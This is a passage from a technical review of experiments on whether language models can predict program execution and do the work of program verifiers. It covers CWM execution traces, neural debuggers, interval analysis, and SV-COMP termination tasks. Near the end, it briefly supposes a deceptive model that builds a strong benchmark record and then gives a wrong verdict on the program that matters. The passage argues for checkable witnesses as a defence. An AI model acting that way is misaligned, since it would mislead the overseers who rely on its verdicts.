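The other seven models had F1 scores between 0.05 and 0.50. Most models were usually right when they predicted a failure, but they predicted that most of the failing tests would pass. If about half of the cases were failures, as the before-and-after design suggests, answering "failed" every time would give a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of about 0.67, which only GPT-5.5 exceeded.

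*CodeCrash* found that models rely on names and comments, and Bogomolov and Zharov attribute the bias to this reliance. Training data may also contribute, since most tests in public repositories presumably pass.

Reasoning settings could again account for part of the gap between models. GPT-5.5 defaults to "medium" reasoning effort (OpenAI, *Reasoning models*), while GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 default to "none" (OpenAI, *Using GPT-5.4*). Bogomolov and Zharov do not state which settings they used. If they kept the defaults, GPT-5.4 could work out what a test would do only within the two to four sentences of explanation that the prompt requested.

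### Failures where tests are weakest

Developers mostly test ordinary inputs, so the bugs they miss tend to involve unusual paths, crashes, long runs, or conditions outside the program. A model that predicts only ordinary runs well would add little to a team's existing tests.

#### Rare paths

Output prediction is a weak test of how well models handle rare paths because the tester supplies the input. For the version of the summation program that skips the addition when i = 37, a model can predict the right outputs for n = 5, n = 10 and n = 20 without accounting for the special case. The changed inputs in the study by Spiess and colleagues are close to the originals, so all ten may follow much the same path through a function. Gemini 3 Pro was right on every input for 97% of programs, but this doesn't show that it would find an input that triggers a hidden bug. CRUXEval's second task, finding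 an input that produces a given output, is closer to bug-finding and to symbolic execution.

#### Exceptions

Python raises an *exception* when it can't carry out an operation. The call `f([3, 1, 2], 3)`, for example, raises an `IndexError` because the list has no fourth item. Spiess and colleagues tested the models separately on 834 changed inputs that caused exceptions or endless loops.

| Prompt | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5 Nano | Gemini 3 Pro |
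|---|---|---|---|
| Original CRUXEval prompt | 15% | 72% | 49% |
| With an instruction and an example about exceptions | 81% | 88% | 98% |

The original prompt is a request for a value and doesn't cover exceptions, so a model that follows it closely may invent a plausible value for a call that crashes. The models could evidently recognise most of the crashes once the prompt allowed for them. But with a prompt that covered types as well as exceptions, GPT-5.2 wrongly predicted an exception in about 4% of the cases it had previously got right.

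Asking a model directly whether code can crash is therefore a better way to look for bugs than asking only what the code returns, which tends to produce a normal-looking answer even if the code would crash.

#### Long loops

The most recent evidence on long runs comes from *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026), published in October. It uses 400 cases from 371 Python and C++ programs, most of them solutions to programming contests. Each program has one input that leads to a shorter run and one that leads to a longer run. In one case, the loop repeats 5 times for the first input and 1,002 times for the second. For the longer run, the models also had to give the values of several variables at a chosen point inside the loop and again just after it. They had no tools and could not run code. These are the results for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in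 the test:

| Prediction | High reasoning effort | Minimal reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Final output, shorter run | 93.0% | 46.2% |
| Final output, longer run | 77.0% | 32.9% |
| Variables inside the loop, longer run | 65.5% | 7.8% |
| Variables after the loop, longer run | 63.5% | 12.6% |

On the Python cases, the four models at high reasoning effort changed from a right answer to a wrong one 339 times in total when given the longer input, and from wrong to right 26 times. Longer inputs also bring larger numbers and different branches, so length may not be the whole cause. A statistical analysis that adjusted for task and model found no clear effect of run length by itself.

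GPT-5.6 Sol was better at predicting the final output of a long run than the values of variables along the way. It may sometimes recognise the algorithm and calculate the result without following the loop, as with the formula that gives 5050 for the sum of 1 to 100, but that would not help with values halfway through. The variable tasks are also harder because several values must all be right. But verification often requires the intermediate values, for example to work out why a solver rejected an invariant.

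The same paper describes a small trial in which GPT-5.6 Sol received a correct loop invariant or a similar fact about each of 12 difficult programs. The model got 24 of 36 answers right without this help, 26 with it when giving only the output, and 24 with it when also explaining its reasoning. In some of the wrong answers, the model stated the supplied fact correctly but then made an arithmetic error or miscopied a value. A solver given a sufficiently strong invariant doesn't need to compute any particular run, so such errors matter much less when the model only proposes the invariant.

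Library code was even harder to predict. One test used 30 inputs to a routine in the Python library NetworkX that finds the cheapest way to send goods through a network. GPT-5.6 Sol got 6 of 120 predictions right, and the other models got none right. One complicated routine does not show how well models predict library code in general.

#### Environment and resources

A model can't work out a server's reply or the contents of a database from a program's text alone. The benchmark in *Demystify the Potential of Large Language Models as World Models of Code*, by Lyu, Huang and colleagues, has 1,160 problems in eight categories, one of which covers programs that depend on their environment.

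Running time and memory use depend on both the machine and what the code does. In Bogomolov and Zharov's tests, GPT-5.4 gave the best estimates of both, but they were typically off by a factor of nearly four. Claude Opus 4.7's time estimates were typically off by a factor of about 15. Most models guessed too high.

The models did even worse at finding time-consuming code. GPT-5.5's first five guesses included the function that took the most time in only 17% of cases, and no other model did better. On average, at least two thirds of the functions each model listed never ran during the test. A team looking for the cause of a timeout would do much better to run a profiler, which measures where a program spends its time.

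Models are better at judging which version of a calculation uses more resources than at estimating how much each version uses. *PerfReasoning* (2026) described two ways of organising a calculation, such as a matrix multiplication, and asked models which would move more data or need more fast memory. The strongest commercial models were right more than 90% of the time. They did much worse when they had to write a program that calculates these amounts. A model might therefore help a reviewer judge whether a change makes code slower, even if it can't predict how long the code will take.

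### What reasoning and newer models change

Longer reasoning removes many of these errors. In the October 2026 tests, it raised GPT-5.6 Sol's overall accuracy from 25% to 75%, DeepSeek V4 Pro's from 9% to 64% and Qwen3.8-27B's from 6% to 39%. Some of the weaknesses that earlier studies found in language models probably arose because the models answered immediately. A low score from a model with its reasoning off is weak evidence of how well the same model could do with more time.

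Current models may score higher than the best results in these tests, because none of the studies tested GPT-6 Sol, which OpenAI has since released. The four-level state-tracking benchmark described earlier did include it, and the accuracy of recent models still fell to chance on long enough series of updates. Better models therefore still have difficulty with long runs, although the difficulty may start at longer runs than before.

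Models predict execution better when they reason at length, but they then do much of the simulation in written text. Hidden states therefore look less promising to a verifier as a source of complete program states. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol gave the right variable values inside a long loop only 8% of the time. A probe might recover some of the values the model failed to report, but given the depth limit on transformers, the model probably never computed many of them.

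## Models trained on execution traces

Models predict execution better when they write out their steps, but an ordinary reasoning model may skip steps and has no fixed format for them. Some researchers have trained models on recordings of real program runs to write complete execution traces in a fixed format. The main open example is CWM, whose string errors were discussed earlier. Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team released it in September 2025 and described it in *CWM* (2025). It has 32 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, but anyone can download it and study its traces.

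### How CWM learns from recorded runs

The team ran Python programs and recorded the local variables at every line, function call and return. The programs included more than 120 million functions from online sources, correct and incorrect solutions to programming contests, and the tests of more than 21,000 code repositories. The recordings leave out global variables and effects outside the program, such as changes to files.

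Each recording then became training text that alternates between variable values and statements. If the summation program is a function `f(n)`, its trace for n = 2 looks like this, with two dots for a value that hasn't changed:

| n | i | s | Statement about to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | | | `def f(n):` |
| .. | | | `i = 0` |
| .. | 0 | | `s = 0` |
| .. | .. | 0 | `while i < n:` |
| .. | .. | .. | `i = i + 1` |
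| .. | 1 | .. | `s = s + i` |
| .. | .. | 1 | `while i < n:` |
| .. | .. | .. | `i = i + 1` |
| .. | 2 | .. | `s = s + i` |
| .. | .. | 3 | `while i < n:` |
| .. | .. | .. | `return s` |
| | | | `return s`, with the value 3 |

The real format is plain text, with special markers between the parts. CWM sees the source code and learns to predict everything after it. To write each row, it must work out the values left by the previous statement and which statement runs next, which programmers call control flow. When i reaches 2, the loop condition is false, and the model has to write `return s` instead of starting another pass. No row records the result of the comparison, so it shows only in the choice of the next statement.

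CWM first trained on 8 trillion tokens of general text and code. In a second stage of 5 trillion tokens, 30% of the data consisted of execution traces and recordings of coding agents at work. Finally, reinforcement learning rewarded it for solving programming and mathematics problems.

To find out what the traces contribute, the team trained smaller versions with 8 billion parameters. Adding traces to the training data raised accuracy on CRUXEval's output task from 44.6% to 73.9%, but the model fixed about the same share of SWE-bench Verified bugs (18.6% without traces and 18.4% with them). Learning to trace short functions evidently doesn't make a model better at repairing real software, at least at this size.

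### Tracing, reasoning and answering at once

The *CWM* paper compares several ways of getting an answer to the same CRUXEval questions:

| What CWM writes before its answer | Before reinforcement learning | Final model | Average tokens, final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free reasoning | 83.3% | 94.3% | 1,164 |
| Full trace | 87.3% | 87.7% | 497 |
| Nothing (ordinary question) | 67.8% | 66.6% | |
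| Nothing (trace format) | 59.1% | 58.1% | |

Writing the full trace scores almost 30 points higher than predicting the return value directly in the same format. Free reasoning does better still in the final model, but it uses more than twice as many tokens. Its lead comes entirely from reinforcement learning, since tracing was four points ahead before that stage. Reinforcement learning rewarded solutions to problems rather than accurate traces, so tracing may be able to score higher than 88%.

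On CRUXEval, about 97% of the states and 97% of the statements that CWM wrote matched the real run exactly, while 88% of its final answers were right. A trace of 497 tokens has roughly twenty rows, so if errors were independent, only about half of all traces would have no wrong states (0.969²⁰ ≈ 53%). The share of correct answers is higher than this partly because some errors don't affect the answer, but probably mostly because the errors are concentrated in a few traces.

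Two examples from the paper illustrate the strengths of each method. In one, a loop inserts a list's own elements back into the list as it goes along. CWM gets this right with a trace, which gives the whole new list after every change. When it reasoned in prose, it noted that the list was changing but still read the wrong element. The other example contains this statement:

`i = max(sequence.index(value) - len(sequence) // 3, 0)`

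For the sequence "hosu" and the value "o", the result is 1 − 1 = 0. The trace format has no place for intermediate steps, so CWM had to give the value of i immediately, and it output 1. When it answered in prose, it computed each part separately and got 0.

### Long traces and strings

Rahmani examined CWM's mistakes on CRUXEval and HumanEval, where its traces led to the right answer 85.0% and 91.4% of the time. Traces ran out of tokens before reaching the end on 0.8% of the CRUXEval questions and 4.1% of the HumanEval questions. On HumanEval, this accounts for nearly half of all failures. Rahmani gives the token limit as 8,000 in the paper but 32,000 in a blog post about the same work.

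These benchmarks consist mostly of short functions, and the problem would be much worse in ordinary software. At about 25 tokens per row, each pass through the summation loop takes about 75 tokens. An 8,000-token budget would run out after roughly 100 passes, and the longest text CWM can handle, 131,000 tokens, would run out after about 1,700.

A trace can also run on because the model has mispredicted what the program does. Rahmani blames one of the unfinished traces on an endless loop over a growing list, but the real program stops and returns three numbers. Its loop goes over `numbers[index:]`, which in Python is a copy that doesn't grow, so CWM seems to have wrongly traced the loop as endless.

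Strings make up 73% of CWM's wrong answers on CRUXEval, excluding unfinished traces, but only 46% of the benchmark's correct outputs. As noted earlier, CWM solved 25% of problems with five nested string operations and 100% of equally deep problems with other data types.

Rahmani's explanation is that CWM reads tokens, not characters. In one test, Python's `rfind`, which gives the last position of one string inside another or −1 if it isn't there, searches for a B with a space on each side in the text " BaB ". The right answer is −1, because each B has an "a" next to it. The tokeniser splits the search string into " B" and a space, and the text into " Ba", "B" and a space. Working from these tokens, CWM reported a match at position 1.

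This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The search string's first token is missing from the text, which should if anything suggest no match. In the "-." example described earlier, where a token was also missing, CWM made the opposite mistake and overlooked a separator that was there. The comparison between data types isn't quite fair either. Several of the non-string functions are trivial, such as returning the input unchanged, while some of the string functions lengthen the text at every step. Putting hyphens between the characters of a six-letter word gives 11 characters, and doing it again gives 21. A better test would use equally long strings and vary only how they split into tokens.

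Rahmani also rewrote the programs that CWM got wrong, splitting complicated expressions so that each part had its own row in the trace and replacing some string operations with loops over single characters. Accuracy on CRUXEval rose from 85.0% to 90.4%, but it could not have fallen, because only the failures were retried. On five nested string operations, accuracy rose only from 25% to 28%. The character loops also make traces longer, so fixing one problem can cause the other.

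### Letting a tool choose the next statement

Another of Rahmani's experiments separates control flow from state. The programs set five variables and then rearrange them up to 128 times, with lines such as `a, b, c, d, e = c, e, b, a, d`. There are no branches, so the next statement is always the next line. But CWM's accuracy still fell as the programs grew, and Rahmani reports that it was 0% from 64 rearrangements onwards.

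The usual cause was a miscopied statement. In one example, a = 6, b = 8 and c = 6, and the next statement was `a, b, c = b, a, c`. CWM wrote `a, b, c = c, a, b` instead, then correctly worked out the result of that statement. When Rahmani supplied the right statement at every step and CWM had to predict only the values, it still got the final values right 90% of the time after 128 rearrangements.

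The paper and the blog post disagree about what Rahmani gave CWM, and how impressive this result is depends on which is right. According to the paper, Rahmani supplied only the statements, so CWM carried its own values through the whole run, and 90% accuracy at the end implies about 99.9% accuracy per step. According to the blog post, Rahmani also inserted the correct values after each statement. CWM would then have needed only one correct update to get the final values right, and 90% accuracy would be rather poor.

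The programs also make copying unusually hard, because they have up to 128 nearly identical lines. On CRUXEval, CWM's statements were about as accurate as its values, so supplying the statements would probably help less with ordinary code.

The experiment nonetheless suggests a hybrid in which an ordinary tool handles control flow and the model supplies the values. In code without branches, the tool needs only the program's text to know which line comes next. At a branch it needs to know whether the condition is true, and that may depend on a value the model predicted. Suppose a program calls a third-party function whose source code is missing:

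```
fee = shipping_fee(order)
if fee > 100:
    hold(order)
else:
    send(order)
```

If the model predicts a fee of 90 when the real one is 120, the tool will take the `else` branch. Every later row may be correct for an order with a fee of 90, but the real program would have held the order. In a loop, a wrong value can change the number of passes. If the model predicts `i = 2` after the first increment in the summation program with `n = 2`, the tool will leave the loop one pass early and return 2 instead of 3.

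A safer design has the tool follow both branches whenever the condition depends on a predicted value, much as symbolic execution does. The tool then uses the prediction only to choose which branch to explore first, but ten such branches in a row can produce 1,024 paths. The tool should also calculate everything it can, including simple arithmetic such as `i + 1`, and use the model only for the values it can't calculate.

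### Neural debuggers

*Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (Beck, Gehring and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that imitates a debugger, a tool that lets a programmer pause a program and inspect its variables. A user or an agent gives the usual commands, such as stepping over a function call or jumping to a chosen line, and the model predicts what the variables will be at that point. The 32-billion-parameter model predicted the next state with more than 90% accuracy for each of the main commands.

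The model still has to predict control flow. If the user asks for a particular line, the model must work out whether execution ever reaches it. Jumping ahead saves tokens, but the model has to work through the skipped steps without writing them down, which language models do badly on long runs. Siems and colleagues, whose recurrent networks tracked variables through Python sessions, point out that skipping a loop leaves a model uncertain about the state that follows, even though the program is deterministic.

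The neural debugger can also work backwards and suggest inputs that could have led to a given state. Usually there are many such inputs. For example, a sum of 10 could come from 4 + 6 or 3 + 7. The model was right 66.5% of the time on CRUXEval's input task, compared with 83.2% on the output task. But working backwards may be more useful for verification, because a tester can run the program on an input that the model suggests will reach a dangerous line, and a wrong suggestion wastes only one run.

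### Testing one's own solutions by simulation

A coding model that could predict what its own programs do might find its own bugs. Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, trained versions of CWM and the smaller Qwen2.5 to do this:

1. They recorded traces of about 30 million functions and 35,000 contest solutions.
2. Another language model rewrote the traces as explanations in ordinary English. The researchers discarded any explanation that ended with the wrong output.
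3. They fine-tuned the models on these explanations, together with general reasoning data.
4. They used reinforcement learning on some 143,000 questions about what a contest solution prints for a given input. A right answer earned a reward of +1 and a wrong one −1. The same stage also trained the models to write solutions.

The resulting version of CWM correctly predicted the output of its own solutions 80.2% of the time on CodeContests problems and 86.5% on LiveCodeBench problems. The original CWM scored 57.7% and 68.6%.

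These scores may overstate how well the model finds bugs, because most of the programs pass the tests. A version of CWM trained only to write solutions passes the public tests, which come with the problem, about 75% of the time on CodeContests and 83% on LiveCodeBench. A predictor that always gave the intended output would therefore score almost as well as the trained model without finding any bugs. The training might encourage the model to predict the intended output, since the questions in the fourth step used only correct solutions. Accuracy on faulty programs alone would be a better measure.

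The model still finds some bugs. In one use of the method, it writes several solutions to a problem, simulates each on the public tests, and submits the one it predicts will pass the most. Maimon and colleagues report that this raises the share of correct solutions by up to 5.5 percentage points, though elsewhere in the paper they put the gain at 2 to 8 points. CWM's result is close to what running the tests would achieve, while the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model falls further short.

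In a second use, the model simulates its solution, compares the predicted output with the expected one, then submits or revises the program. In one example, the program had to determine whether typing a text with some backspaces could produce a given word. The model predicted that its program would output "NO" for a case where the right answer was "YES", and found that the code left out the option of pressing backspace before anything had been typed. The table shows how often CWM's final submissions passed the public tests and the hidden tests that determine whether a solution counts as correct.

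| Feedback during revision | CodeContests, public | CodeContests, hidden | LiveCodeBench, public | LiveCodeBench, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (single attempt) | 74.7% | 60.8% | 82.9% | 61.0% |
| Simulated tests | 82.5% | 63.2% | 87.1% | 62.3% |
| Real tests | 86.1% | 65.3% | 88.5% | 63.8% |

On the hidden tests, simulation achieves about half the gain of real execution. On CodeContests, revision fixed a wrong solution in 10.4% of cases but broke a correct one in 5.0%. The method lowered the scores of models without the special training. The original CWM lost 4.8 points on CodeContests and 7.4 on LiveCodeBench, and Qwen3-32B lost 10.6 and 20.1.

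Pass rates differ much more between public and hidden tests than between simulated and real execution. With real execution, 86.1% of the CodeContests submissions passed the public tests but only 65.3% passed the hidden ones. Even a perfect simulator would leave that 21-point gap, because it can show only what a program does on the inputs it simulates.

### Does a trace reflect the model's own computation?

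A model's trace may record how the model reached its answer, but the model could also have reached the answer in some other way and produced the trace alongside it.

CWM seems to do much of its computing in the rows it writes, and its accuracy drops by almost 30 points without them. In the example of the miscopied statement, the next values followed from CWM's incorrect copy rather than the original statement in the program, so the model was evidently using its own text. Siems and colleagues found a similar dependence when they fine-tuned a small pretrained transformer, Qwen3-0.6B, on sessions of 64 rearrangements. Its accuracy fell as the sessions revealed the variables less often, and it failed on the hardest rearrangements unless the variables were revealed after every command.

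But CWM can also answer 58% of the CRUXEval questions without a trace, so its answers to those questions may not depend on the trace even when it writes one. A trace also doesn't show how the model evaluates a single statement. When CWM wrote i = 1 instead of 0 in the "hosu" example, the trace didn't show which part of the expression it had got wrong.

Prose explanations are less reliable as records. Tang, Ye and colleagues (2026) argue in *ExecVerify* that a model trained on another model's explanations may learn only to imitate them, because the training doesn't check the intermediate steps. In one training example that Maimon and colleagues published, the explanation describes a value as growing by 1 at each step, when it stays at 1 throughout. The example still passed the filter, which checked only the output, because the output was right. Tang and colleagues instead reward a model for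 correctly predicting the next statement and the variable values. They report that a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way performs about as well as 32-billion-parameter models on tests of code reasoning.

Recurrent networks can track the state without writing it down. Siems and colleagues attributed this ability to a single component in the twelfth layer of the network that learned to follow rearranged variables. Restricting that component sharply reduced accuracy, while restricting any other component in the same layer made no difference. A trace written by such a network could report what it had already computed, whereas CWM relies more on writing the trace to compute the state.

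## Models doing the work of a program analyser

An execution trace covers one input, while a program analyser has to cover all inputs. Several groups have tested whether a language model could do the analyser's job without a solver. In these tests the model is a replacement in the sense used earlier, because nothing checks its result.

Much of the evidence comes from SV-COMP, the International Competition on Software Verification, in which tools compete on thousands of C programs. Each task pairs a program with a property, such as always stopping or never using freed memory. The organisers publish the right answers, which makes it easy to score a language model alongside the tools, but the answers may therefore be in the models' training data.

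### Intervals by prompt

In *Can LLMs Formally Reason as Abstract Interpreters for Program Analysis?*, Mitchell, Kim and colleagues (2025) translated 22 programs from SV-COMP 2019 into a very small language and numbered every location in the code. They then used two prompting strategies to ask four models for the interval of each variable at each location.

The *compositional* prompt has the model go through the program statement by statement, updating the intervals as it goes. At an `if`, it works out both branches and merges the results. At a loop, it repeats the body, widening the intervals until they stop changing.

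The *fixed point equation* prompt has the model first write an equation for each location. For example, the interval just inside a loop must include every value that arrives from before the loop or from the end of its body, except those that fail the loop condition. The model then solves the equations by keeping a list of locations whose intervals may still change, and stops when the list is empty.

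UAutomizer, one of the leading SV-COMP tools, checked the answers. The table shows for how many of the 22 programs every interval was sound.

| Model | Compositional | Fixed point equations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20 | 15 |
| GPT-4o | 13 | 8 |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 10 | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B | 7 | 6 |

Gemini wrote correct equations for all 22 programs but solved them soundly for only 15. Models using this strategy often failed to detect that the intervals had stopped changing, and kept putting locations back on the list until their answers were cut off. They could set up the analysis but couldn't complete it, much as CWM's traces fail on long runs.

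The scores are generous in that they measure soundness but not precision. A model that answered "anything from −∞ to ∞" everywhere would have scored 22.

One of Gemini's mistakes shows the difference. The variable i had the interval [0, 0], and the program was about to enter a block that requires i ≤ 9. The right step is to keep only the values that meet the condition:

[0, 0] ∩ (−∞, 9] = [0, 0].

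Gemini answered [0, 9]. A condition can only remove values, so the interval should not have grown. The answer is still sound, because [0, 9] includes 0, but it is less precise. If the block computed 1/(i − 5), the analysis would now give a false alarm. If the model had instead cut [0, 20] down to [0, 8], the mistake would have looked just as minor, but the analysis would have lost the real value 9 and missed any bug at i = 9.

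The models also forgot to widen, and sometimes applied statements in the wrong order. Another error, which Mitchell and colleagues call short-circuiting, is to give a final interval that the prescribed steps could not have produced. An analyser that does this can't be trusted, though the interval may still be a useful guess for a sound tool to check.

Two reasoning models, o1 and DeepSeek-R1, did better on a small follow-up test. Both got every interval right on three of four programs with nested loops, using either strategy. The fourth program has loops nested six deep and 33 locations. DeepSeek-R1 got the intervals right at 31 locations with equations but only 8 with the compositional prompt, and o1 never got more than 10 right. All these models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores probably understate what current models can do.

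### Imitating KLEE

KLEE is a widely used symbolic execution tool for C. For each path it explores, it writes out the conditions that lead down the path and an input that meets them. This can take a long time, because the number of paths may double with every branch.

In *Can Large Language Models Simulate Symbolic Execution Output Like KLEE?* (2025), Feng, Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 80 short C programs and KLEE's output for each, then tested it on 20 more. The model produced the right number of output files, one per path, for 4 of the 20 programs. This measure doesn't account for what the files contain. The model also found the path with the most conditions in 4 cases.

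The matches were mostly on programs with five paths or fewer. For one 15-line program, KLEE produced 1,002 files and the model predicted 12. Eighty examples are very few to learn this task from, and GPT-4o is old, so the experiment provides little evidence about the limits of language models. But the task is a poor choice for a model. A conventional program can easily list a thousand paths without omissions, while doing so is laborious for a model that writes one token at a time, and an incomplete list guarantees nothing about the missing paths.

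### Following one path at a time

A symbolic execution tool also has to decide whether any input can follow a given path. *Can Large Language Models Reason About Complex Execution Paths?* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on this task in Python, which has no widely adopted symbolic execution tool.

In one task, the models received a complete path through a solution to a programming problem and had to find an input that makes the program follow it exactly. The 509 paths averaged 233 statements, 103 of them branches or loop tests. The best model, o4-mini, succeeded on 65.6% of the paths, and GPT-4.1, the best of the proprietary models without reasoning, succeeded on 46.8%. Most models fell below 40% on paths with more than 50 branches.

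The prompt helped the models a lot by stating which way every branch went and numbering every pass through a loop. Without the loop numbers, o4-mini's score fell to 50.3%, and with neither the loop numbers nor the branch outcomes, to 20.0%.

The researchers ran each input and compared the path it took with the intended one, so nobody has to trust the model here. An input that follows the intended path proves that the path is possible. If the model finds no such input, the path may still be possible.

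The models were much less reliable at recognising impossible paths. In another task, they classified 2,010 paths as possible and harmless, impossible, or possible until a division by zero. Qwen3-235B had the highest accuracy, 82.9%, but always answering "division by zero" would have scored 71.9%. The model identified only about 17 of the 258 impossible paths.

DeepSeek-R1 made the opposite mistake. It identified almost all of the impossible paths, but also rejected about 1,100 of the 1,752 possible ones. A symbolic execution tool that skipped every path the model labelled impossible would have missed most of the paths that lead to a real crash.

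The label definitions may have contributed to this. A path that crashes never reaches its later statements, so a model could reasonably call the whole path impossible. In one case, DeepSeek-R1 found the division by zero, went on checking the branches after it, and changed its answer. But the definitions can't be the full explanation, because DeepSeek-R1 still recognised only 28% of the possible paths when Wang and colleagues removed the crashing paths and left a choice between "possible" and "impossible".

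### AutoExe: paths without a solver

Symbolic execution tools translate each path into a formula for an SMT solver, and much ordinary code resists translation. A server that reads from a network, stores records in a linked list and loops until the connection closes is hard to express in a solver's language. Li, Meng and Duck (2025), in *Large Language Model powered Symbolic Execution*, keep the division into paths but leave the code as code and ask a language model about it. Their tool, AutoExe, works as follows:

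1. It parses the program and groups together all paths that visit the same set of statements. A loop can run any number of times, but there are only finitely many such groups, so the procedure always ends.
2. For each group, it builds a smaller program that leaves out the branches the group never takes and the statements that can't affect the property.
3. It asks the model whether the property holds for each of these programs, starting with the shortest.
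4. If the model answers "no", AutoExe reports that program as a counterexample. If the model never does, AutoExe reports that the property holds.

Suppose a program sets z to x + 2 if x > y and to x·y otherwise, and the property to check is z > y. AutoExe produces two small programs. In the first, x > y and z = x + 2, so the property holds. In the second, x ≤ y and z = x·y. Given the second program, GPT-4 answered that the property fails for x = 1, because z then equals y.

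Across seven open models, AutoExe was more accurate on average than showing the model the whole program. On 85 Python programs, where the property was the problem description in ordinary English, average accuracy rose from 86.4% to 91.1%. On 31 Python and C programs with handwritten properties, it rose from 65.9% to 72.4%, a difference of two programs.

The 85 Python programs may be a poor test of bug-finding. They are published solutions to the problems described, so most are presumably correct, and a model that always answered "holds" might score very well. This could explain why, with AutoExe, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters scored 98.8% and Llama 3.3 with 70 billion scored only 84.7%.

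Li and colleagues show that if the property holds for every small program, it holds for the original. This would amount to a proof if a solver checked the small programs in step 3, but when a language model checks them, one wrong "yes" is enough to pass a faulty program. Splitting also gives the model more chances to raise a false alarm. If a correct program splits into ten parts and the model judges each correctly 95% of the time, independently, it will clear the program only 60% of the time. AutoExe's parser is also approximate by design, so the tool doesn't strictly guarantee that it splits the program correctly.

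In return, it covers more cases than a conventional tool. CrossHair, a conventional symbolic execution tool for Python, found no counterexamples in the Python programs with handwritten properties, and it can't read properties written in English.

### Does the program stop?

Termination is another property that verification tools try to prove. Sultan and colleagues gave five models all 2,328 termination tasks from SV-COMP 2025. The programs average about 6,000 tokens, much longer than most programs in the experiments above. About two thirds stop on every input, and the rest run forever on at least one input.

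The researchers used the competition's scoring, which punishes errors heavily:

| Verdict | Points |
|---|---|
| "Always stops", correct | +2 |
| "May run forever", correct, with an accepted witness | +1 |
| "May run forever", correct, without an accepted witness | 0 |
| "Unknown" | 0 |
| "May run forever", wrong | −16 |
| "Always stops", wrong | −32 |

Wrongly declaring that a program always stops is the worst error, because somebody may then deploy software that hangs. It loses 32 points, which cancels sixteen correct "always stops" verdicts at 2 points each. If a model is right with probability p when it answers "always stops", it gains points on average only if 2p > 32(1 − p), which requires p above 94%, so a less confident model should answer "unknown".

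The prompt recommended this, but GPT-5 answered "unknown" only 0.5% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 0.3%. GPT-4o did so 26% of the time. To make the verdicts more reliable, the researchers also sampled ten of a model's answers to each task and used the verdict only if all the answers other than "unknown" agreed. Otherwise they recorded "unknown".

| | Single answer | Ten answers must agree |
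|---|---|---|
| PROTON (tool, first in the competition) | 3,685 | |
| GPT-5 | 3,211 | 3,520 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2,737 | 3,448 |
| UAutomizer (tool, second) | 3,334 | |
| CWM | 1,491 | 3,129 |
| Qwen3-32B | 225 | 2,895 |
| AProVE (tool, third) | 2,219 | |
| GPT-4o | −5,145 | 546 |

The highest possible score was 4,079. With the agreement rule, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have come second and third among the tools, even though neither had special training or prompting for the task. Both models have since been superseded.

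The ranking needs careful interpretation, however. The score gives equal weight to four groups of tasks, the smallest with 34 tasks and the largest with more than 1,800, so a task in the smallest group counts over fifty times as much as one in the largest. The models also produced 20 answers per task on large computers, while each tool had 15 minutes on four processor cores. Agreement among ten answers from the same model does not rule out mistakes that the model makes every time.

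GPT-5 almost never failed on programs that test ordinary loops, arrays and recursion, but it failed on 15% of a group of programs that run several threads at once, mostly by predicting an endless run that can't happen. All the models did worse on longer programs.

#### CWM's own test

CWM's developers had already tested it on termination, using simpler Python functions translated from SV-COMP and another collection. Sultan and colleagues report that CWM and Qwen3 both did well on that test. Giving functions and variables meaningless names did not lower the scores, which the researchers cite as evidence that the models were not recalling memorised answers. This is only indirect evidence about the C programs, because the researchers did not repeat the renaming on them.

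The full SV-COMP tasks were harder for CWM. Its ten answers disagreed, or were all "unknown", on 22% of tasks, compared with 3% for GPT-5. CWM beat Qwen3-32B, a model of the same size without CWM's training on execution traces, but the two models differ in many other ways, so learned simulation may not be why. CWM's lead over Qwen3-32B was large when single answers were scored, partly because CWM answered "unknown" more often.

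### Right verdicts without witnesses

A *witness* is the certificate that SV-COMP requires for the claim that a program may run forever. It describes an endless run in a finite way, as a route into a loop and a circuit that the program can then repeat without end. Here is a simple case:

```
x = read_number()
while x % 2 == 0:
    x = x + 2
```

The witness for this program is a small graph. It leads from the start to the loop, includes the assumption that x is even, passes through `x = x + 2` and returns to the top of the loop. It doesn't have to specify a value for x. A validator uses an SMT solver to check that the program can follow the graph forever, which it can, because an even number plus 2 is even.

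When GPT-5 correctly stated that a program may run forever, the validator accepted its witness 41.4% of the time. The rate was 40.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 30.6% for CWM, 27.3% for GPT-4o and 24.8% for Qwen3-32B. Bad formatting explains few of the rejections except for CWM, about a quarter of whose witnesses were malformed. Most of the rejected witness graphs were well-formed but described behaviour that the program doesn't have, or at least that the validator couldn't confirm.

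For oversight, the witness matters more than the verdict. A team that receives a witness can check it with a validator, however good or bad the model is. Without one, the team has only the model's track record, which comes from public benchmark programs and may not carry over to the team's code. A deceptive model could build up an excellent record and still give a wrong verdict on the program that mattered, but a sound validator would reject a false witness.

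The 41% figure also understates the gap, because SV-COMP's scoring in this study requires no witness when a program always stops. A model earns two points for the verdict alone, even though a witness is possible. In the summation program, for example, n − i falls by one on every pass and the loop ends when it reaches zero, so the program must stop. GPT-5 supplied an accepted witness for only about 14% of all 2,328 tasks.

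Conventional tools get the same two points without a witness, and some have no proof either. The winning tool, PROTON, proves non-termination soundly but falls back on "high-confidence" checks for termination, according to Sultan and colleagues.

The format and the checking may explain some of the missing witnesses. The competition accepts a witness if any of several validators confirms it, while the study used only UAutomizer. Sultan and colleagues also tried a simpler format on 40 short programs, asking for a formula that describes exactly the inputs on which the program runs forever. For the program above, the formula is "x is even". Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 87% of the formulas and 80% of the graphs right at the first attempt. On 40 programs involving products and squares, it got 77% of the formulas right.

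A formula is easier for a person to read, but the researchers graded it by having a solver compare it with a human-written one. New code won't have a human-written formula to compare against. To turn the model's formula into a certificate, a tool would have to prove that the program runs forever on every input that satisfies it.

### Newer models on memory safety

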